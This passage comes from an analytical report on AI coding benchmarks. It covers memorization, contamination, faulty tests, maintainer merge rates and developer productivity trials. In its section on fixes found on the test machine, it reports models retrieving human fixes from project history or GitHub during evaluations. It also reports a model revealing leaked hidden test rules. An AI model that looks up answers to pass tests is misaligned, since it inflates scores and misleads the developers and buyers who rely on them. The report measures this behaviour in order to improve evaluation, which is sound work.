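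For two of these, the Django tasks about usernames and authentication, the model wrote an identical patch in all five sessions, taking under six seconds on average and showing no reasoning. The patches applied cleanly and passed the tests, though the model had not seen the project's code. On the Astropy task, which Claude Opus 4.5 had partly recited for OpenAI, Opus 4.6 analysed the problem first and wrote a different patch each time. Because these are different models, this doesn't prove that one model can both recite a fix and reason its way to one. But it suggests that labelling a task "contaminated" because one model recited the fix may misdescribe how another model solves it.

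A model can also give identical answers without having memorized them. Song set the model to always choose its most likely next word, so answers could differ only because of small variations in the computing hardware, and a short answer has few places to differ. In Gemini's recitation, the issue for `django-11099` states the corrected expression. If the real issue does too, any competent model would give the same answer on first reading. Song tested one model on nine tasks, so the results can't show how common either behaviour is in the other 491.

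### What familiarity adds to the score

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, came closest to measuring the effect on the score. They disguised the projects and checked how many tasks the models could still solve. The disguise has four layers:

1. A language model rewords the issue.
2. A program renames the project's files, functions and classes. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite` wherever it appears. When the model issues a command, the program translates the names back, runs the command on the real project and disguises the output.
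3. The order of functions within the relevant files changes.
4. A model rewrites the code around the bug in a different style, without changing what it does.

For the last two layers, the researchers ran the tests to confirm that the bug was still there and everything else still worked. All the models ran in mini-SWE-agent, the plain scaffold.

| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
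| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% | −6.0 |
| GPT-5.1, Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% | −11.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 300 tasks from Verified | 56.7% | 42.3% | −14.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 newer tasks | 17.27% | 17.27% | 0 |

Gemini's score would probably drop less on Verified as a whole, because the researchers ran it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage. Most of the drop came from the new names, which on their own lowered the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered scores by 2.0 points at most. The models also spent much longer exploring the code when the tasks were disguised. On one Django task, a model took 217 actions instead of 37 to produce the same patch.

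Misleading names would also slow down a human programmer, so Chen and colleagues repeated the test on tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The disguise made no difference to the score, and the number of actions rose by 8%, compared with 76% on Verified. This supports their view that the disguise had kept the models from using information memorized in training, but the control is small, since GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110 tasks. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same share as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, a difference that random variation could hide.

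The loss of 6 to 14 points comes from hiding useful knowledge of a project as well as memorized answers. A model that knows Django well will fix Django bugs faster, which helps anyone using it to work on Django. For a company's private code, which the model has never seen, the disguised score is probably the better guide. The loss may also understate memorization, since a model could still recognize a disguised bug from what the code does.

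Chen and colleagues also revealed the issues to models bit by bit and checked their answers for details they had not yet been shown. Every model showed clear signs of knowing more than 65% of the tasks, and for more than 18% it recalled part of the actual fix or the tests. The loss of 6 to 14 points on disguised tasks is modest by comparison, so the models could evidently solve many of the tasks they recognized even in disguise.

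### A developer's own check

Developers can see their training data, and some try to remove benchmark tasks from it. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it does this but still found signs of memorization in SWE-bench Verified and two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual. In one task, Mythos Preview worked out and tested its own solution, then produced the exact helper functions used in the human fix.

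To estimate the effect, Anthropic had a Claude model compare every patch with the human fix and give a probability that the patch came from memory. Copied comments and code counted as evidence, unless any competent programmer would have written the same thing. If any model's attempt at a task looked suspicious, Anthropic dropped that task for all models and then recalculated the scores. At its reference setting, this removed 8–15% of each benchmark. Mythos Preview's pass rate stayed roughly the same, and its lead over the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points.

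Mythos Preview's lead on the full benchmarks was 13.1 points on Verified (93.9% against 80.8%), 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement, and points out that the model also did better on internal benchmarks that are not in any training data. This seems right for Verified and Pro, at least with respect to copied answers. A loss of 3.5 points would matter more on Multilingual, but Anthropic doesn't say which benchmark the loss occurred on.

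If a model includes `edit_only` because it remembers the release notes, the rest of its patch need not resemble the human fix, so Anthropic's search for copied text could miss the patch. Anthropic also concedes that the results are consistent with Mythos Preview having memorized some harder tasks that the older models could not solve. The check would still have caught wholesale copying, and it found little that affected the comparison.

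Leakage is much worse in some other developers' models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) tested four openly available base models by giving them a few solved examples and one test question, then letting them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to write out the next questions in the test, with their answers. The study counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it, including any options and the reference answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, leaked 96% of the programming test HumanEval, in one case copying a typing error from the original, and 35% of the main GPQA set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base leaked 9% of HumanEval and no complete GPQA question.

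The researchers then marked every leaked question as wrong. Averaged over 20 benchmarks, ERNIE's score fell from 85.2% to 68.6%, dropping it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points. This overcorrects, because ERNIE could surely have solved some of the leaked questions unaided. Its HumanEval score, for example, fell from 100% to under 4%. SWE-bench was not among the 20 benchmarks. But because these models differed so widely, the amount one developer's model has memorized is a poor guide to the amount another's has.

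The same study found signs that hidden tests had leaked into a finished model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, is to write a harmony for four voices in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, its answer included the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, which are not in the task description. During ordinary work, its output included hidden rules of this kind in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with one task for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

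### Fixes found on the test machine

Programmers use a tool called Git to record every change to a project, and the SWE-bench tasks came with this record. The benchmark's designers had reset the code to its state before each fix, but in 2025 users discovered that many of the later records were still there. A system that could run commands could search the history and read the human fix. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, from the company Poolside, describes the same flaw in SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from 2025, and in another benchmark in the family. A system with internet access can also find the merged pull request containing the fix on GitHub.

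In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a report by the coding-tool company Cursor, Jain measured how often models look up answers during the test. A model read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which had passed. It judged that Opus had found the fix on the web in 57% of the attempts and in the project's history in 9%. Opus had retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful attempts. Cursor then erased the history, cut off the internet except for installing software packages, and ran the tests again.

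| Model | Benchmark | Open access | Access closed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Pro | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | SWE-bench Pro | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | SWE-bench Multilingual | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | SWE-bench Multilingual | 77.8% | 74.4% | 3.4 |
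| Claude Opus 4.6 Max | SWE-bench Multilingual | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

The two results for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro show that a model can retrieve many fixes it doesn't need. If 63% of its successes involved a retrieved fix, those successes accounted for 55 of its 87 points, but it lost only 14 points with access closed. It could apparently have solved about three quarters of the tasks where it retrieved a fix without looking anything up.

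A difference of 14 points is still large when comparing models. Opus 4.6 hardly looked anything up, and its score on SWE-bench Pro changed by less than a point. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 led it by 14.8 points with access open and by 6.0 with it closed, so more than half of the apparent improvement came from retrieved fixes. The size of the effect varies with the instructions, and Jain found more attempts to look up fixes when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. According to *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a guide to a corrected version of the benchmark, closing these routes lowered GLM-5.2's score by 21.5 points.

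Preventing a system from looking up answers is easier than removing memorized ones from a trained model. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without network access and deletes all project history from after the original issue. The maintainers of SWE-bench have also removed the later history from their own test environments, although Cursor was still using older copies. Cutting off the internet also prevents a system from reading online documentation, as a programmer would, so part of the drop in Cursor's figures may come from losing legitimate help.

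### How much of the 2024 rise this explains

Claude 2 had probably seen much of the same code as the models of 2024. Liang and colleagues note that earlier models such as LLaMA and PaLM had already trained on code from GitHub. Yet Claude 2 scored only 4.4% on Verified. Contamination could explain the rise only if later models had seen the fixes more often or were much better at using what they had seen.

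From late 2023, developers could download the SWE-bench tasks and fixes together, and copies may have entered later training data. Larger models also tend to memorize more, which may be why Claude 4 Opus reproduced far more edits than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Claude 4 Opus dates from 2025, so its result can't explain the rise in scores in 2024. Among 2024 models, GPT-4o reproduced edits in 18% of the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 12%, yet GPT-4o scored 12 points lower than a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same scaffold.

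A large part of the rise happened without any new training data. GPT-4 scored 2.8% on SWE-bench Verified with keyword search and 22.4% with SWE-agent, even though any fixes it had memorized in training were the same in both set-ups.

The last and largest step, to o3, is also hard to attribute to memory. o3 named the faulty file on Verified 14 points more often than GPT-4o. On newer issues from the same projects, where it is much less likely to have seen the fix, its lead was still 11 points. Most of its advantage in locating bugs therefore carried over to less familiar tasks. (Liang and colleagues tested the o3 released in April 2025, not the preview.)

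The disguised projects give a rough upper estimate of how much familiarity contributed to the rise. The four models that Chen and colleagues tested lost between 0.3 and 0.6 in log-odds on Verified. An equal loss would lower o3's score from 71.7% to between 58% and 65%. Even if Claude 2 gained nothing from familiarity, the rise from its score to o3's would still be at least 3.4 in log-odds, compared with 4.0 before the adjustment. o3 may have relied on memory more than those models did, but it would have to have relied on it several times as much for contamination to be the main explanation.

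Looking up fixes probably mattered even less in 2024. Claude 2 could not do it because the keyword-search set-up could not run commands. The agents of 2024 could have searched the project history, and outsiders cannot rule out that o3 did, because OpenAI has not disclosed its scaffold. But Opus 4.6, a much later and more capable model, gained less than a point from open access in Cursor's tests.

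## SWE-bench Pro: the harder replacement and its audit

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released the previous September. Five months later, OpenAI audited Pro too and withdrew the advice. Pro's designers had tried to avoid both memorized fixes and unfair tests, but did not fully succeed at either.

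### What the designers changed

The benchmark that Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe has 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, in three sets.

| Set | Tasks | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Open to everyone |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from start-ups | Scale keeps the tasks private but publishes scores |

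The tasks in Pro are longer than those in Verified, where 161 of the 500 human fixes change only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues left out edits that small, and the average fix in Pro changes 107 lines across four files. The public tasks are in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. No project supplies more than about 100 of them, so none dominates as Django does in the original SWE-bench.

The designers relied partly on copyright to keep the fixes out of training data. The open-source projects all use copyleft licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to do so on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. But anyone can still download it, and the deterrent seems to have been weak. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5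 in April 2026, it noted alongside the model's SWE-bench Pro score that labs had seen "evidence of memorization".

The designers also rewrote the task descriptions. They started from commits, the saved changes in a project's history, which often come with little explanation. For each task, people wrote a problem statement in the style of a GitHub issue and a list of requirements based on what the hidden tests check. Where the tests call a new function, the description includes its name. One task is to add Google Books as a source of data for Open Library, a catalogue of books. Under the requirements, a function called `stage_from_google_books` must fetch the data, and the program must log a warning and skip the book if Google returns more than one match. In Verified, a system might have had to guess such a name, as with `get_annotation` in the Pylint task.

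GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to tests that reject valid solutions when the system hasn't been told what the tests require. That probably explains much of the difference, but the list of requirements also supplies some of the design work that a programmer would otherwise have to do.

### From 70% to 23%

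Scale AI's launch announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), contrasted scores above 70% on Verified with 23.3% for GPT-5 and 23.1% for Claude Opus 4.1 on Pro. Scale AI presented the drop as a sign of how much harder and more realistic the new tasks were. The tasks are harder, but the test conditions also changed.

Scale ran the models in SWE-agent and stopped each attempt after 50 turns or $2. The company's leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, also has results from runs with up to 250 turns and no cost limit. On the same tasks, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort scored 25.9% in the first setup and 41.8% in the second, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% and 42.7%.

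GPT-5 also worked badly with this scaffold. In the capped run, it submitted no patch for 394 of the 731 tasks, and a model classified 380 of these failures as incorrect tool use. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, GPT-5 scored about 25 points higher in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, than in one that offers only a command line. The difference was about 4 points for the later GPT-5.4.

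In log-odds, the fall from 70% to 23.3% is 2.0. Higher limits alone recover 0.7 for GPT-5 and 1.3 for Claude Sonnet 4. Familiarity with the projects in Verified added 0.3 to 0.6 for the models that Chen and colleagues tested on disguised code. The rest must reflect longer tasks, new programming languages and unfair tests, but these effects interact, so subtraction can't isolate the contribution of difficulty. Measuring that would require running the same model, in the same scaffold and with the same limits, on two equally familiar sets of tasks.

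### Public and private code

The commercial set comes closer to a test of contamination, because its code has never been on the internet. Morph, a company that sells access to coding models, reproduces Scale's recent scores for the set. The first four rows below come from Deng and colleagues, and the last three come from Scale's leaderboards.

| Model | Public set | Commercial set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
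| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Claude Sonnet 4's 9.1% is more fairly compared with 17.6% than with the public score of 42.7%. Morph uses the 42.7%, which gives a gap of about 34 points, but that score comes from the run with higher limits, and the 9.1% probably doesn't.

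Every model does worse on the commercial set, by 0.2 to 0.8 in log-odds, which is similar to the effect of disguising the projects in Verified. Contamination could explain this, but so could harder code. If harder code were the only cause, all models should lose about the same amount, but GPT-5.4 lost far more than Claude Opus 4.6. However, with 276 tasks, the margin on each commercial score is about 6 points, and the contrast between these two models only just exceeds what chance could produce. Scale's 858 held-out tasks could help, since they resemble the public ones and nobody has been able to practise on them, but Scale is keeping those results off its public leaderboards.

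### The climb to 80.3%

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the audit of July 2026, reports that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. These two scores, too, come from different conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% in Scale's capped run, while a June 2026 survey of leaderboards on the website Wombatech attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own scaffold. At the time, the best score on Scale's standardized leaderboard was 59.1%, 17 points above GPT-5's uncapped result. The 57-point rise overstates the progress, but 17 points probably understates it, because Scale had not tested Claude Fable 5.

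Some of the rise may also come from models looking up answers. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that one leading model had copied the human fix from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved only 237 of those 351 tasks.

By November 2026, the highest developer-reported score was 89.9%, for Claude Opus 5.5. Scale's leaderboard still had Muse Spark 1.1 on top with 61.5%, but it did not list Claude Opus 5.5 or most other recent models.

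### OpenAI's audit

OpenAI first ran an automatic filter on the task descriptions, the tests and the models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways.

In one review, AI agents examined each task. They could run tests and read the project's code to see whether a programmer could have worked out a missing detail. After several independent passes, a researcher read the summaries and made the final decision. This review classified 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the public set, as broken.

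In the other review, five experienced software engineers looked at each flagged task. They formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the human fix before seeing the filter's analysis, and sent disagreements for further review. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) broken. OpenAI estimated from the two results that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

It sorted the flaws into four kinds:

- Overly strict tests require details of the human fix that the description doesn't mention.
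- Underspecified descriptions leave out behaviour that the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.
- Misleading descriptions point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

OpenAI retracted its recommendation of Pro and called for experienced developers to write tasks specifically for new benchmarks. It said Pro's tasks were flawed because programmers had originally written the descriptions for colleagues who could ask questions, and the tests to check one particular change.

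OpenAI's models compete on this benchmark and were well behind Anthropic's at the time, so it is useful that Scale's later work gives a similar figure. Dan and colleagues, most of them at Scale, went through all 731 tasks and repaired or discarded 480. About half of those needed changes only to the grading software or the test environment, so the total is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%. Unstated requirements, contradictions and insufficient tests, which correspond roughly to OpenAI's four kinds of problem, affected 190 tasks, or 26%. Writing out the requirements had not eliminated overly strict tests either. Aggarwal and Hu, whose two AI judges looked only for such tests, flagged 35% of the public tasks, compared with 23% of Verified.

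The balance between strict and lenient tests is less certain. In February 2026, an independent reviewer used Claude to check 100 random Pro tasks and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task, from the forum software NodeBB, is to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an address. Another task, from Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has a test that requires a wrong answer. Flipt's "is not one of" rule should return true when the number 3 is compared with the list 5, 3.14159 and 4, but the test requires false. The reviewer also found requirements that describe the human fix in much more detail than the tests need.

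OpenAI's engineers named low test coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and its agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter that chose the 286 tasks for close review relied partly on traces of failed attempts, and lenient tests seldom cause an attempt to fail. OpenAI didn't review the other 445 tasks as closely.

### Why 70% is not a ceiling

A model can score above 70% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because it can pass some of the broken ones. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks out of 731, which leaves 482, or 66%. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3%, or 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249. Claude Opus 5.5's 89.9% would require at least 175.

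Some of the faults counted as "broken" make a task harder to pass, but a low-coverage test makes it easier. If the roughly 69 tasks with low-coverage tests (the engineers' 9.4%) count as passable, the limit rises to about 75%. The rest of the gap must come from tasks whose tests are too strict or whose descriptions are incomplete or misleading. As on Verified, a system can pass these by guessing well or by knowing the fix.

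Datacurve, a start-up with a competing benchmark, also found that Pro's tests misgrade patches. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve picked 30 Pro tasks at random, ran ten models on them three times each, and used another model to judge whether each patch solved the problem. Pro's tests had rejected 24% of the correct patches and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. At those rates, a system that wrote a correct patch for every task would score 76%. Several systems have scored higher, so correct patches from strong systems must fail less often than that sample suggests.

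The repaired version gives the clearest evidence that the old failures often came from flaws in the tasks. One task, from the security scanner Vuls, is to list the applications on a Mac. When an application's name is unreadable, the hidden test requires its folder name without the ending, so `Sample.app` becomes `Sample`, but the description didn't mention dropping the ending. None of the set-ups that Dan and colleagues tried had solved the task. After they added the missing rule to the description and left the test unchanged, all five systems passed. They report 18 such tasks that every set-up had failed, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of them.

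### Repairing the old tasks or collecting new ones

Dan and colleagues' version, SWE-bench Pro V2, keeps 642 tasks. Twenty-three engineers spent 404 hours deciding which complaints were justified. When one of them corrected a description, another who had never seen the task wrote a solution from the new text, and the correction was kept only if that solution passed. A company of Scale's size can afford this work, but the new version was almost saturated at release. Claude Opus 5 solves all but four tasks (99.4%). On a harder subset of 51 tasks, scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, which still separates weaker systems but not the best ones. The corrections also don't address memorization, because the original code fixes are older than the models.

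Some benchmarks are continually refreshed to keep their tasks newer than the models' training data. SWE-rebench collects recent issues from GitHub every month and marks in red any model released after some of the tasks. In its February 2026 batch of 57 tasks from 46 projects, Claude Opus 4.6 led with 65.3%, at a cost of $1.12 per task. The same model had scored 51.7% on the 48 tasks of the January batch, according to AI-Radar (2026). Between the two batches the tasks changed, and SWE-rebench removed a limit of 80 steps and began to name the functions that the tests call, so the 14-point rise was not an improvement in the model. With 57 tasks the sampling error is about 12 points either way, so these scores can rank models only roughly and can't show progress from one month to the next.

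Someone also has to keep adding new tasks. SWE-bench-Live (2025) had 1,565 tasks from 164 projects by June 2025 and was meant to grow every month. In March 2026, its website still listed the June update as the latest.

Private code avoids most contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) tests systems on code the company licensed from businesses, using short instructions like those an employee might receive. One task is to fix a billing service that works with an outside tax service and a ledger, so that each business charges the right tax and exempt customers pay none. In September 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score, 38.8%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.8%. In the same scaffolds, these models solved 99.1% and 96.9% of SWE-bench Pro V2.

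The contrast is striking, but Real-SWE has only ten tasks. Each system tried each task eight times, and the 80 attempts are as informative as 80 separate tasks only if success doesn't depend on the task. In that case, the margin of error on the 38.8% score would be 11 points either way. If success depended entirely on the task, the margin would be about 30 points. Outsiders also can't check whether the tests are fair, which mattered a great deal on Pro. A low score on private code could mean that the work is hard or that the tests reject good solutions.

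### Writing tasks for the purpose

Datacurve's benchmark, DeepSWE, takes the approach OpenAI recommends. Epoch AI describes its 113 tasks, set in 91 open-source projects, as written from scratch and never submitted to those projects, so models could not have learned an existing fix. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the tests check only what the finished program does, regardless of the names or structure in its code. *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt* says the solutions are about 5.5 times as long as Pro's, and reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis has replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its indices. Scores still leave some room for improvement. The tracker LLMReference lists, among other results, a score of 74.3% from an Anthropic system card of November 2026.

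In Datacurve's own check, DeepSWE's tests rejected 1.1% of correct patches and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones. DeepSWE is Datacurve's product, so these figures deserve some suspicion, but outside evidence supports them. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) had a model rate the tests of several benchmarks by the same standard, and 110 of DeepSWE's 113 tasks met it, compared with 461 of Pro's 731.

Each task requires skilled labour, which keeps the benchmark small. With 113 tasks, a single run has a margin of error of about 8 points. The protection against contamination is also temporary, because Datacurve publishes the reference solutions with the tasks, and future models may train on them.

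### Publishing the audit

Ganhotra's proposal of "no leaderboard without an audit trail", which *Communications of the ACM* has accepted for publication, would apply to all of these benchmarks. Anyone who publishes a score would also have to publish how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what steps were taken to prevent leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should also report a separate score for that part.

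OpenAI has published its conclusions about Verified and Pro but not its verdict on each task, so nobody else can recalculate a score without the broken tasks or check whether the verdicts were right. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, when OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on Expert-SWE, but outsiders don't know what the test contains or who reviewed it.

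An audit trail costs less than a new benchmark if the audit has already been done, and much more if it hasn't. It doesn't fix the benchmark, and buyers may go on reading only the headline number. Another drawback is that publishing the unstated requirements gives the next generation of models the details missing from the task descriptions. For a benchmark still in use, it may be better to add those details to the descriptions, as Dan and colleagues did, so that every system gets them.

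## From passing tests to usable software: reviews, trials and longer work

Hidden tests check how a patch behaves on certain inputs, but a project's maintainers also have to read the patch, decide whether to accept it, and later build on it. How much they can learn from a high score depends partly on the benchmark's tasks, and the 500 in SWE-bench Verified are a narrow selection.

*What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an analysis for Epoch AI by Brand and Denain (2025), reports that nearly half of the benchmark's tasks come from Django and over 80% come from the five largest of its 12 projects. About 87% of the tasks fix bugs, 9% add a new feature and 4% reorganize existing code. Half of the tasks date from 2020 or earlier.

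Most of the tasks are also short. OpenAI's screeners expected 196 of the 500 to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and only 45 to take more than an hour. The human fixes in the shortest group change five lines on average. But the time estimates may be too low. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had engineers fix four of the tasks in the shortest group, which took them 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Those engineers may not have known the projects well, and four tasks are too few to correct the estimates for the other 496.

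The resolve rate counts a ten-minute fix and a four-hour fix equally. If tasks in the four time bands take 8 minutes, 30 minutes, 2 hours and 6 hours each, the whole set represents about 260 hours of work. A system that solved all but the 45 longest tasks would score 91% but leave 40% of that work undone. Brand and Denain conclude that a score near the maximum would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects by themselves. People would still have to handle design and new features.

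### What maintainers would accept

Four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in Verified, reviewed 296 AI patches for METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models dating from June 2024 to September 2025. All but 31 had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they would any contribution, and either accepted each one or asked for changes. METR didn't tell them who had written the patches, and asked them to ignore missing tests. Contributions to a real project would normally need tests, so the review was lenient in this respect.

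The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes and accepted only 68% of them, although all had been merged years earlier. Reviewers disagree with each other, and these reviewers couldn't run the project's automatic checks. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that 100% matches the human fixes. The adjusted merge rate averaged 24 percentage points below the test score.

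In the unadjusted figures, the five models' patches passed the tests on an average of about 56% of tasks, and maintainers would have merged a patch on about 21%. They accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that had passed, a little over half the 68% rate for human fixes. That 68% is based on 47 patches, so it is uncertain by about 13 points, and METR's margins of error don't account for that. This uncertainty alone could put the adjusted gap anywhere from 18 to 30 points.

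Some of the rejected patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something else or didn't fix the issue, faults that better tests could have caught. The mix varied by model. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 tasks, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches because many of the additional passes had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed on only three more tasks than Claude 4 Opus and improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 had much more trouble with quality than the Anthropic models.

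This pattern may come from how developers train models. Walden Yan of Cognition, the maker of Devin, wrote in a post reprinted by Backlist that evaluations have driven most of the progress in coding agents. He credits two years of reinforcement learning with raising SWE-bench scores from Devin's 13% to more than 75%. If the reward depends on tests, training would do little to teach a model a project's conventions, since no test checks them.

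METR's study measures how often a model's first draft is good enough. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor usually revises after a review, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. In a small check, maintainers would have accepted a failing patch on only 1 of 27 tasks. That is fewer than one would expect from the audits of Verified, but METR had not picked these patches at random.

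An earlier comparison suggests that a rejected patch can still save a developer time. In August 2025, METR's own reviewers looked at patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for 18 larger tasks, whose human fixes changed over 500 lines on average. The model passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of its patches was ready to merge. The reviewers estimated that fixing a patch that had passed would take another 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

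Merge rates also rose over time, though more slowly than test scores. METR puts the difference at 9.6 points a year on the adjusted scale. Its adjusted and unadjusted results together imply that the merge rate rose by about 18 points a year and the test score by about 28. Merge rates would rise by fewer points than test scores even if maintainers always accepted the same share of passing patches, so the difference doesn't show that newer models were writing more patches that merely satisfied the tests. METR also considers its trend weak evidence. With only the models that held the record when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and for scikit-learn it reverses.

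The maintainers did not review any patches by o3. At the average acceptance rate for the five models, o3's score on Verified would fall to about 27%, before any adjustment for strict reviewing. That is still six times Claude 2's unreduced score.

### Whether developers finish sooner

In early 2025, METR ran a randomized trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for about five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. They took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed. They had predicted that AI would make them 24% faster, and after the trial they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

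METR notes that the best models of the time could complete 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks unaided. The two results can both be true because they measure different things. The unaided score counts only the patches that pass, while productivity depends on how long a person takes with the tool, including writing the request, waiting for an answer, and reading and repairing it.

Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand. A developer using an agent spends d minutes on the request, the wait and the review. With probability p the patch passes the tests, and the developer needs another r minutes to make it acceptable. Otherwise the developer throws it away and starts again. The expected time is

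d + p·r + (1 − p)·h

For a one-hour task, suppose d and r are each 20 minutes, with r based on the METR reviewers' estimate of a third of the total. With an agent that passes half the time, the task takes an average of 20 + 10 + 30 = 60 minutes, so the developer saves no time. With one that passes 80% of the time, it takes 20 + 16 + 12 = 48 minutes, so a 30-point rise in the score reduces the time by 20%.

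The numbers are invented, and real developers can do better by handing over only the tasks that suit the agent or by doing something else while it works. A model that seldom finishes a task can also save time by explaining unfamiliar code. The developers in the trial needed this less than most because they knew their code very well, so the slowdown may not apply to people who are new to a project.

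METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, some of the original developers and a larger group of new ones. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include no effect, and METR warned when it published the results in February 2026 that the data had become unreliable:

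- More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. These were probably the tasks where AI would have helped most, so the estimates are likely to be too low.
- METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who signed up.
- Some developers ran several agents at once, which makes it hard to say how long any one task took.

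METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier. Such a change would fit the rising benchmark scores, but neither trial gives a trustworthy figure for its size.

### Twenty requests in a row

SWE-bench gives every system a fresh copy of human-written code for each task, but a developer who uses an agent for weeks has to build on the code it wrote earlier. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), by Cuadron and Gupta of Amazon, introduces BOBA-Bench to test this situation. The benchmark has 280 chains of 20 requests each, reconstructed from the histories of 140 Python projects. Each request starts a new conversation with the agent, which works on the code as it stood after the previous request. Hidden tests check the code after every request, but the agent never sees the results.

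Ten models completed 95% of the requests on average when each request started from the developers' own code. They completed only 51% of the chains, where completing a chain means that the project passed every test after the twentieth request. The table shows five of the models. The second column of figures is the single-request rate raised to the 20th power, which is the share of chains that would have no failures if requests failed independently.

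| Model | Single requests | Expected for 20 independent requests | Chains with no failure at any step | Chains correct at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96.5% | 49% | 55.8% | 66.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 94.8% | 34% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
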